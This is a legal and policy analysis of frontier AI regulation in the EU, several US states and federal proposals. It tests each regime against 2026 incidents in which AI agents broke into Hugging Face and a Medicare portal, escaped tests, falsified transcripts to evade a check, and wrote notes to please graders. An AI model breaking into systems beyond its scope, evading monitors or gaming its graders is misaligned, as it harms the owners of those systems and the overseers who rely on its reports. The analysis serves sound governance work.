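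On 30 November Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted it. The company had raised the standards it must meet before training and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones.

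OpenAI's pauses followed an attack, a capability warning and an escape, whereas Anthropic's delay came before any known problem with the model in question. Acting early is less disruptive than stopping a run halfway, and it gives staff time to fix environments before a model has learned from them. But in both cases, each company set its own standard and decided whether it had met it.

### Who should decide that the case is good enough

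A company that judges its own safety case can weaken its standards when a competitor gets ahead. Anthropic, for example, had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards, but it dropped that guarantee in February 2026. It now commits to a delay only if it considers itself the leader in AI and believes the risk of catastrophe is significant, according to Security Careers Help's *Anthropic abandons core AI safety promise*, a second-hand account based on reporting by TIME. Under this policy, two developers that each believed the other was ahead could both keep training, however dangerous they thought their models were.

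Anthropic had changed its safety commitments before. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safety requirements before it had a model at the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 at the third level without keeping that promise in full. Anthropic answered that a later revision had replaced the 2023 policy, and that its current policy defined the capabilities that would trigger the fourth level. The answer is reasonable but limited, and it confirms that the company could rewrite the commitment before it became inconvenient to keep.

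The November delay counts against the most cynical reading, since Anthropic postponed a major model within two weeks of its stock market debut. But it doesn't show what the company would do if it were behind its competitors. Two months earlier, Mowshowitz had judged Anthropic clearly ahead at the high end and argued that it could therefore wait. OpenAI says that its own pause hurt it competitively and that it could not know whether other developers applied comparable standards, InfoCom reported. It therefore wants shared standards, but has not said how anyone would enforce them.

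Defenders of the present arrangement reply that only the developer knows its systems well enough to write the case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic's record supports this. In February its staff noticed a model in training writing notes to an imaginary "reviewer", took this as a sign that it was learning to please its graders, and discarded three days of training. An inspector who visited once a quarter would probably have missed it.

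This is a good argument for having developers write the case, but not for giving them the final say on whether it is good enough. Amodei himself proposes that regulators should be able to block training inside a company if they find the risk unacceptable. Even without that power, a law could require the developer to file its conditions for stopping and restarting before a run begins. The developer could still relax a condition later, for example when a rival pulled ahead, but it would have to report any change and the reason for it.

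## The European Union's AI Act

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the largest AI models to test them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But legislators designed the Act mainly for products on the European market, and most of the 2026 break-ins happened while developers were training or testing their models. Lawyers therefore disagree about whether the Act covers those break-ins.

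### Models with systemic risk

The strictest rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models apply to those with "systemic risk". According to the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, this risk is specific to the most capable models and could significantly affect the EU market, through the models' wide reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

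Article 51 presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives the same threshold. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the threshold.

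Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so the Commission may also designate a smaller model. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The criteria include the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan the computing power for large training runs in advance, so the two weeks can start before training ends. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains.

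### The four duties in Article 55

Developers of these models have four further duties, the first three of which appear in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*:

- They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it fail or misbehave.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that may come from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use.
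- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.
- They must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

None of these duties explicitly covers a model that enters someone else's system. The fourth mainly addresses theft. The first two can cover an agent that exceeds its scope, but only if the developer treats that behaviour as a systemic risk. Article 55 also does not set a permitted rate of violations, a share of runs that developers must monitor, or a reporting deadline in days.

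### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in some of this detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must still show the Commission that it complies with the Act by other adequate means. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic report on the Act's enforcement.

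The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is for developers of models with systemic risk. Signatories write a framework that sets out how they will assess risks and what level of risk they consider acceptable. Each company still sets its own standard, as OpenAI does with its safety cases, but it gives the regulator, the AI Office, an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it.

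According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Cyber offence covers models that enable large, sophisticated attacks. The attack on Hugging Face arguably fits both. The Medicare break-in fits neither well, because it was small and technically simple, and nothing suggests that OpenAI could not have stopped the agent.

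An appendix to the Code comes closer to this kind of case by listing model tendencies that can be sources of risk, including acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that would bind a person in the same position, and colluding with other AI systems. A signatory could meet this part of the Code with a behaviour test like the UK AI Security Institute's. But the Code treats these tendencies as factors in assessing a larger risk, so a signatory doesn't have to measure how often its model exceeds its scope.

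The Code requires signatories to carry out a full risk assessment, at a minimum before the model goes on the market, and lighter evaluations throughout the model's life. They run the lighter evaluations at "trigger points" that they choose themselves, based for example on training compute, stage of development or the tools available to the model. Live internet access would be a sensible trigger point after the Medicare case, but the Code does not require developers to use it.

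Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the Act itself requires outside testing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), a Portuguese report. But Article 55 doesn't mention outside evaluators, so a developer that hasn't signed the Code could argue that thorough internal testing is enough.

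The Code is weakest on monitoring. Its monitoring measure applies only after a model is placed on the market, so it would not have required OpenAI to watch the Medicare agent. The security measures begin earlier. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) mentions preventing unauthorized network access, protecting unreleased models' parameters and guarding against insiders. These measures are meant to keep the model from leaking. A sandbox that stops a model from copying itself out might also stop it from reaching a health department's server, but not if it allows access to the web.

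The Code also sets deadlines for the first report of a serious incident:

| What the model led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

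After first reporting a serious incident, signatories send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

The five-day deadline seems to cover a break-in by a developer's own agent. In the Medicare case, it would have expired by 17 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. But the five days start only when the developer becomes aware of the incident, so the weeks before OpenAI found the break-in would not have counted. Signatories must also look for incidents in media reports and incident databases, but these would not have revealed this one.

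### Whether unreleased models are outside the Act

The case for excluding unreleased models is based on the Act's definitions. Article 3(63) defines "general-purpose AI model" to exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before they are on the market. Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development activity before that point. The duties in Article 55 apply only to "providers", and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the EU market, which means supplying it there for the first time.

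The legal writer Zhang Ying considers these definitions together in Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) and concludes that OpenAI's internal research model fell outside them, but accepts that the law leaves real room for interpretation. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told the broadcaster Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

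The Commission disagrees. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. Several provisions support this view:

- Article 55 itself refers to risks that may stem from a model's "development".
- Article 52 can require a developer to notify the Commission while it is still training the model.
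- Recitals 114 and 115, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, call for risk assessment and cybersecurity throughout the model's life, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* points out.
- Recital 97 exempts some purely internal uses of a model, but not if the model has systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).
- The Code's own preamble counts development before a model reaches the market as part of its life cycle.

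These provisions differ in legal weight. A recital can help a court interpret an article but can't override it, and the Code is not legally binding. The Commission's best argument is the reference to development in Article 55, because it is in the operative text. Critics can answer that Article 55 applies only to providers. On their reading, a company must have addressed the risks of developing a model only if it releases the model.

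The Commission has a stronger case where a related model is already on sale. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the Commission's guidelines treat anything the original developer builds on a large pre-training run as the same model. A research model that shares a pre-training run with a product on the EU market would therefore count as on the market too. The AI Office could ask OpenAI which run produced the research model that attacked Hugging Face. The other model in that attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already commercially available, so an exclusion for work done before release is hard to apply to it.

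Treating related models as a single model could also help developers. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a developer might claim that extra time for a new model built on an old pre-training run.

Under an exception in Article 2(8), the Act still covers testing in real-world conditions. It defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, partly to verify that the system meets the Act's requirements. Ordinary training with internet access does not fit this definition well, although the phrase "real-world conditions" seems to describe an agent doing research on the live web.

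A Commission official took a narrower position than the life-cycle argument, telling Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, and cited Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service. The table shows how the three readings would apply to different cases.

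| Case | Duties begin at release | Enforcement begins after an escape that affects the EU | Duties cover the whole life cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol at Hugging Face | Probably covered | Covered | Covered |
| Research model at Hugging Face | Not covered, unless it counts as a released model | Covered | Covered |
| Non-public model at Medicare | Not covered, unless it counts as a released model | Probably not covered | Covered |
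| Unreleased model that tries to escape and fails | Not covered, unless it counts as a released model | Not covered | Covered |

The official's position would make enforcement depend on where the victim is and begin only after an escape, too late for a duty to test in advance to prevent the damage. The life-cycle reading fits the purpose of Article 55 better, but it is hard to reconcile with the exclusions in Articles 2 and 3 when a developer never intends to release the model. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

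### Whether a break-in is a "serious incident"

Even if the Act covers a model, its developer has to report only serious incidents. Article 3(49) defines these by their consequences, and unauthorized access alone is not among them. The listed consequences are a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

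The Hugging Face attack might qualify, but it is unclear whether copying data and code counts as serious harm to property. If the data included personal information, the fundamental-rights category could apply, because EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right. The same question arises for the database that Claude Opus 4.7 entered. The Medicare case is much weaker, because the agent obtained aggregate statistics and technical files from a server in Australia.

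The Code's deadline for cybersecurity breaches suggests that its drafters wanted reports of such attacks. But a voluntary code can't widen a definition in the Act, so a developer that hadn't signed could report less.

Two OpenAI cases show that the threshold for reporting is uncertain. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, argues that the company filed one report that the Act may not have required. OpenAI filed no formal report about a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. Soares says the Act required one. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed it, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. Euractiv's caution seems justified, because contact with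 a public registry would have to cause one of the listed harms to meet the threshold.

A developer can also tell the Commission about an incident without filing a formal report. On 31 July, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of their incidents before disclosing them publicly, according to CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*. Informal briefings are quick, but they don't have to include the timeline, causes and corrective measures that the Code requires in a report.

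### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data, and also asked about copyright. Arab 48 reports that more than 30 companies sent replies about safety and security, which seems to confuse the two sets. Mondaq's account is more detailed, and Soares also treats the training-data requests as separate. The figure of 30 therefore shows little about how many companies have had to answer questions on unauthorized access.

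The security questions are relevant to the 2026 incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they include whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Euronews reported on 14 October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after the AI Office decided that the documents they had provided voluntarily were insufficient.

On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents. Virkkunen told the panel that such incidents had also occurred at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Soares reports that Google had disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test.

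On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall view, partly because companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen spoke of opening investigations as a possible later step, although several news reports call these requests an investigation.

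If a developer does not adequately answer the Commission's questions, Article 92 allows the Commission to demand access to the model and evaluate it. Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Withdrawal from the market is a strong sanction for a product but does not directly affect a model that was never for sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer could also say it had shut one model down and was now using another. He suggested that regulators specify what they could require, such as restricting a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem. Such a restriction would address the break-ins much more directly than withdrawal.

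The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a company for giving misleading information or refusing access to a model.

Before 2 August 2026, the duties applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them. The break-ins at Hugging Face, Medicare and the companies whose systems Claude entered all happened in that period, so a fine for that conduct would be open to challenge. The Commission could more easily defend a fine for later conduct, such as a failure to report an incident that the company discovered after that date, or the escape of OpenAI's research model on 20 September.

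Limited capacity may also hinder enforcement. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that just over 40 of the office's staff worked on AI safety. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office needed more political backing, resources and technical expertise.

More staff would help the AI Office evaluate models, but it would still need developers' records to reconstruct past break-ins. Samwald and colleagues warn in the Code that information about an incident may be lost or overwritten before a company learns of it, so signatories agree to keep track of relevant information in advance.

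## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws on frontier models, but none of the laws would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare break-in. Only California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was in force at the time, having taken effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a renegotiated version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, but its main duties begin a year later.

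The laws share most of their wording. The table summarizes them using AGORA's unofficial copy of the Californian act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025); the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) and the sections that follow it; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
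|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10²⁶ FLOP in training | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
| What a large developer must assess | Catastrophic risks from its models, and its safeguards against them | Same | Same, from 2028 |
| Internal use | Covered, with summaries to the state, normally every three months | Same | Same |
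| Reportable incident | Death or injury after access to model weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | Same | Same |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours after a reasonable belief |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
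| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Would the Medicare break-in be reportable? | No | No | No |

### What developers must assess

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, but none of the three laws prescribes a test. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does one of several listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

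A California State Assembly committee noted that a 2025 draft of SB 53 would only require developers to "explain whether and how they assess, mitigate, and manage catastrophic risks". The final law leaves them similar freedom. New York's law is slightly stricter because the New York State Senate's *Section 1421 Transparency requirements* (2026) makes developers describe their methods "in detail". That would help the state challenge a vague framework, but a developer could still comply without testing how its model behaves on ordinary research tasks.

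A framework becomes binding once the developer publishes it. If a developer commits to pausing a run when staff can't resolve an urgent alarm, and staff let the run continue, the state can seek a penalty. This gives developers a reason to promise little. They can also weaken the framework later if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The state laws are clearer than the EU's AI Act about internal use. A developer's framework must cover risks from using models inside the company, including "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". But the regular summaries to the state cover only assessments of catastrophic risk, so a developer could leave out the Medicare break-in if it considered the incident too minor to affect that risk.

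The laws also require developers to publish a report on each new model, but only when they release it. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as release. The laws would therefore not have required a report on the non-public model that entered the Medicare portal.

### An agent in a statistics portal

All three states define a "critical safety incident" in the same four ways. None of them fits an agent that enters a statistics portal, takes some files and hurts nobody:

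- **Access to the model's weights.** The definition includes "unauthorized access", but to the weights (the model's parameters), not by the model to someone else's computer. The access must also result in "death or bodily injury".
- **Catastrophic harm.** The law covers harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". An agent's break-in could count as a cyberattack without human oversight, but copying aggregate statistics comes nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.
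- **Loss of control.** This counts only if it is "causing death or bodily injury".
- **Deception.** The model must deceive "the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Medicare agent got around the portal's restrictions, and there is no evidence that it deceived OpenAI.

The attack on Hugging Face is a harder case. It caused no known deaths and no reported damage approaching $1 billion, but the agents tested ways of falsifying their transcripts to get past a check they thought OpenAI had installed. The laws exempt deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception, so the exemption probably would not apply. OpenAI could argue that the trials were small and did not demonstrate a higher risk of catastrophe. The developer makes that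 judgement first, and if it decides that the incident does not meet the legal definition, the state may never learn of it.

The high threshold keeps reports of minor faults from distracting regulators from the few that need urgent attention, but it also excludes incidents that could warn them before anyone is hurt. Removing the words about death and injury from the loss-of-control category would help. The federal FRONTIER bill does this, according to *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*, a post on the forum LessWrong. That change might still not cover the Medicare case, because the developer could argue that it never lost control, since it could have stopped the agent at any time. A separate category for unauthorized access by a model would avoid that argument.

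### How the laws count later training

The threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is ten times the EU's. Compute from the original training run counts toward it, as does compute from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". A model that uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning is therefore a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶.

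If the developer makes another version from the same pre-trained model with only 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning, that version totals 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and stays below the threshold. The two versions could behave very similarly. The European Commission's guidelines would treat them as one model, but the state laws seem to count each version separately.

The laws are less clear about a company that modifies someone else's model. If the company adds 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to a model that another developer trained with 9.5 × 10²⁵, the total exceeds the threshold. But California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". The company itself used only about a tenth of the total, so it probably would not qualify as a frontier developer.

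The reference to intention also affects when the duties begin. In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a run that it intends to take past the threshold. The model may not count as a frontier model until the run crosses the threshold, which could be late in reinforcement learning. By then its agents may already have learned to leave each other notes or look for ways out of their environment. Illinois' definition does not mention intention, so a developer there could more easily argue that the duties begin later.

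New York's original bill, as published by the State Senate, also covered models made from a frontier model by distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. The final law dropped this provision. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether outsiders could verify which models the law covers.

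### Deadlines, recipients and penalties

The Medicare case shows how much the deadlines differ. If it had been reportable, and the reporting period had started on 12 August, by which time OpenAI had documented the break-in, the deadline would have been 15 August in New York and Illinois and 27 August in California. OpenAI told Services Australia two weeks after the California date. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) also describes California's period as considerably longer than the other two.

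But these reports would have gone to state officials, and the incident-reporting provisions do not require a developer to tell the owner of the affected system. California's Office of Emergency Services may pass a report to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Illinois has a similar list, and neither list includes foreign governments. New York's is broader, as the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) allows officials to send reports to "other governmental entities". All three states exempt the reports from public-records requests, so a victim could not find out through such a request either.

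California's online portal accepts incident reports from the public as well as from developers, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, so a victim that already knows about an incident can report it.

A $1 million penalty equals about two days of OpenAI's spending on searching its old records. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, it is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) allows up to $3 million for each violation after the first, as does Illinois. Even that amount is modest for the companies behind the 2026 incidents.

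The penalty clauses in all three states also apply only to large developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that has trained a frontier model must report critical incidents, but these clauses set no fine if it doesn't.

New York and Illinois, unlike California, require large developers to register by filing a disclosure statement that names their owners and three contact people. Developers must also pay a share of the cost of running the scheme. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* lists a penalty of $1,000 a day for not filing. The statement gives officials someone to call after an incident, but it contains nothing about tests or monitoring.

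### What the Illinois auditor examines

In 2025, before any of these laws required audits, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that enforcement of California's law would depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The 2026 incidents support this criticism, since journalists and outside researchers revealed several of them.

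California and Illinois protect employees who work on critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. New York's final law has no whistleblower protection or audit requirement, although earlier drafts had both, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California's 2025 draft would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

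Illinois kept the requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year. It applies from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

The Illinois statute requires the auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks, public reports and internal-use summaries, explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes these audits more broadly, as examining "model risks and mitigations", but the statute does not require the auditor to test a model. A company whose agents often enter other people's systems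 could pass if its framework sets no rule about agents exceeding their scope.

A different section of the act covers incident reporting, so it is outside the audit's main scope. The auditor would have to check whether the developer followed its own procedures for identifying and responding to critical incidents, but not necessarily whether it filed every report on time.

The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general.

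Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact it on grounds that include trade secrets and the developer's cybersecurity. A description of a weakness in a test environment or monitor could be a security risk if it became public, but it is also the information a regulator would most need. The developer must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, but the audit clause does not clearly give officials a right to see it.

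### California's two laws on auditors

In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on auditors. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria and an application process by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider their technical staff, methods and independence from the companies they assess.

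SB 813 does not require developers to hire a designated auditor. The auditors report annually to the agency and the legislature on their own methods, governance and funding, but the act doesn't require them to give the state their findings about a particular model. Developers do have an incentive to be audited, because an audit that follows a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The other bill, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

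These laws may end up most useful to Illinois, which requires audits but does not approve the auditors. Illinois could treat designation in California as evidence that an auditor is competent, even though California itself would not require anyone to use designated auditors.

### New Mexico's proposal

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, and state representative Linda Serrato plan to introduce a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Safety and Accountability Act in the legislative session that begins in January 2027. According to KANW, the bill would require large AI companies to submit their own risk assessment to a new office in the state's justice department 30 days before they start training a frontier model. California, New York and Illinois do not require such a filing for individual training runs.

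An assessment written before training can't include tests of the finished model. It could include results from the previous model, a check that the training environment is isolated, and the monitor's detection rate, much like OpenAI's proposed safety cases. Its usefulness would depend on what counts as the start of training. If the duty applied only to pre-training, it could miss changes to the later reinforcement learning. If it applied to every reinforcement learning run, a developer might have to file constantly and wait a month each time. KANW does not mention any power for the office to block a run.

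Companies would also have to report a loss of control within 24 hours. Serrato and Torrez cite the attempts on the University of New Mexico's digital library as an example, which suggests they want reports even when an agent fails to get in. They also say their bill resembles the measures in California and New York. If they copy those states' definition of a critical safety incident, it will exclude the library attempts that prompted the bill.

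Data centres in New Mexico would have to alert the state to "anomalous" use by their AI customers. An operator can see unusual power consumption or network traffic, so it might notice hundreds of agents attacking another company, but it would be very unlikely to notice one agent sending a few requests to a statistics portal. "Anomalous" also needs a definition, because a customer's usage can change sharply when an ordinary training run starts.

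The state could fine companies and recover what it spent responding to an incident. Torrez expects the proposal to change as the technology advances.

### The objection to differing state rules

Industry's main objection is that companies would have to follow a different set of rules in each state. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball makes this case in a draft federal statute, arguing that such rules discourage innovation, fragment safety practices and hinder competition, particularly for start-ups and open-source developers. Ball would let states keep their general laws and their powers over how people use AI, but would set developers' obligations nationally.

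So far, this objection has limited support in the three state laws. Their definitions and thresholds are nearly identical, and a company could meet all three reporting deadlines by following the shortest. Start-ups with revenue below $500 million are exempt from the framework and audit duties. The objection would be stronger if New Mexico passed its bill, because a company that trains one model for the whole country can't easily delay its training in one state only. It would be stronger still if several states required separate audits with different standards. SB 813 is meant to limit that cost by requiring the agency to accept work done for similar requirements where practicable.

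State officials reply that Congress has left them to act. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes a federal debate that had stalled over innovation, competitiveness and the reach of government. When he signed SB 315, Pritzker said that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). Torrez, who had joined other attorneys general in a letter urging Congress to regulate, made the same complaint. Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, compared it to government safeguards for cars, electricity and air travel, the Daily Herald reported.

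This is a good answer to the argument that states should wait, but it doesn't justify differences between their rules. The laws partly address those differences. California and New York can let developers meet a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's own if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. Illinois would accept federal rules in place of its whole act, but only if they also required independent audits.

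## Federal proposals in the United States

The states' offers to defer to federal rules have had no effect so far, because Congress has not passed any. Members of both parties have introduced bills on frontier models, and Anthropic has circulated a draft of its own. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The proposals differ most in what would require a developer to report or allow the government to step in.

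### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico revealed on 16 October 2026 that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a draft bill. According to CNA's account of the report, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

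Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each developer and its models. The developer could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other federal agency or officer could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

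The figures match the state laws' definition of a catastrophic risk, so the Medicare break-in again falls far below them. Even OpenAI's incidents combined would probably fall short. The company has informed more than 100 organizations, and 100 victims would have to lose an average of $10 million each to reach $1 billion. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), notes that no incident the leading developers have disclosed has caused widespread deaths or damage on that scale.

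The attack on Hugging Face is a less clear case, because the draft's standard depends on what a model may do next as well as how bad that would be. The Commerce Department could have argued that agents able to take over several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours might do far more damage at a bank or a hospital. But it would have had to show that such an attack was imminent, and Hugging Face had locked the agents out a week before OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible.

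Anthropic's procedure would also have been too slow to stop the attack. An evaluator that completed its assessment on 11 July, the day the agents got in, would have had until 14 July to report, but the attack ended on 13 July. The procedure is better suited to deciding whether a product may stay on sale than to responding to an emergency.

Even without an imminent catastrophe, the draft would require developers to test their models, publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and report "critical safety incidents" to the Commerce Department. These duties could cover an ordinary break-in if the definitions were broad enough. But Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* says the proposal mirrors language in California's SB 53. If Anthropic also copied that law's definition of a critical safety incident,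 OpenAI would not have had to report the Medicare break-in to the federal government either.

The draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States might then be unable to require reports of smaller break-ins.

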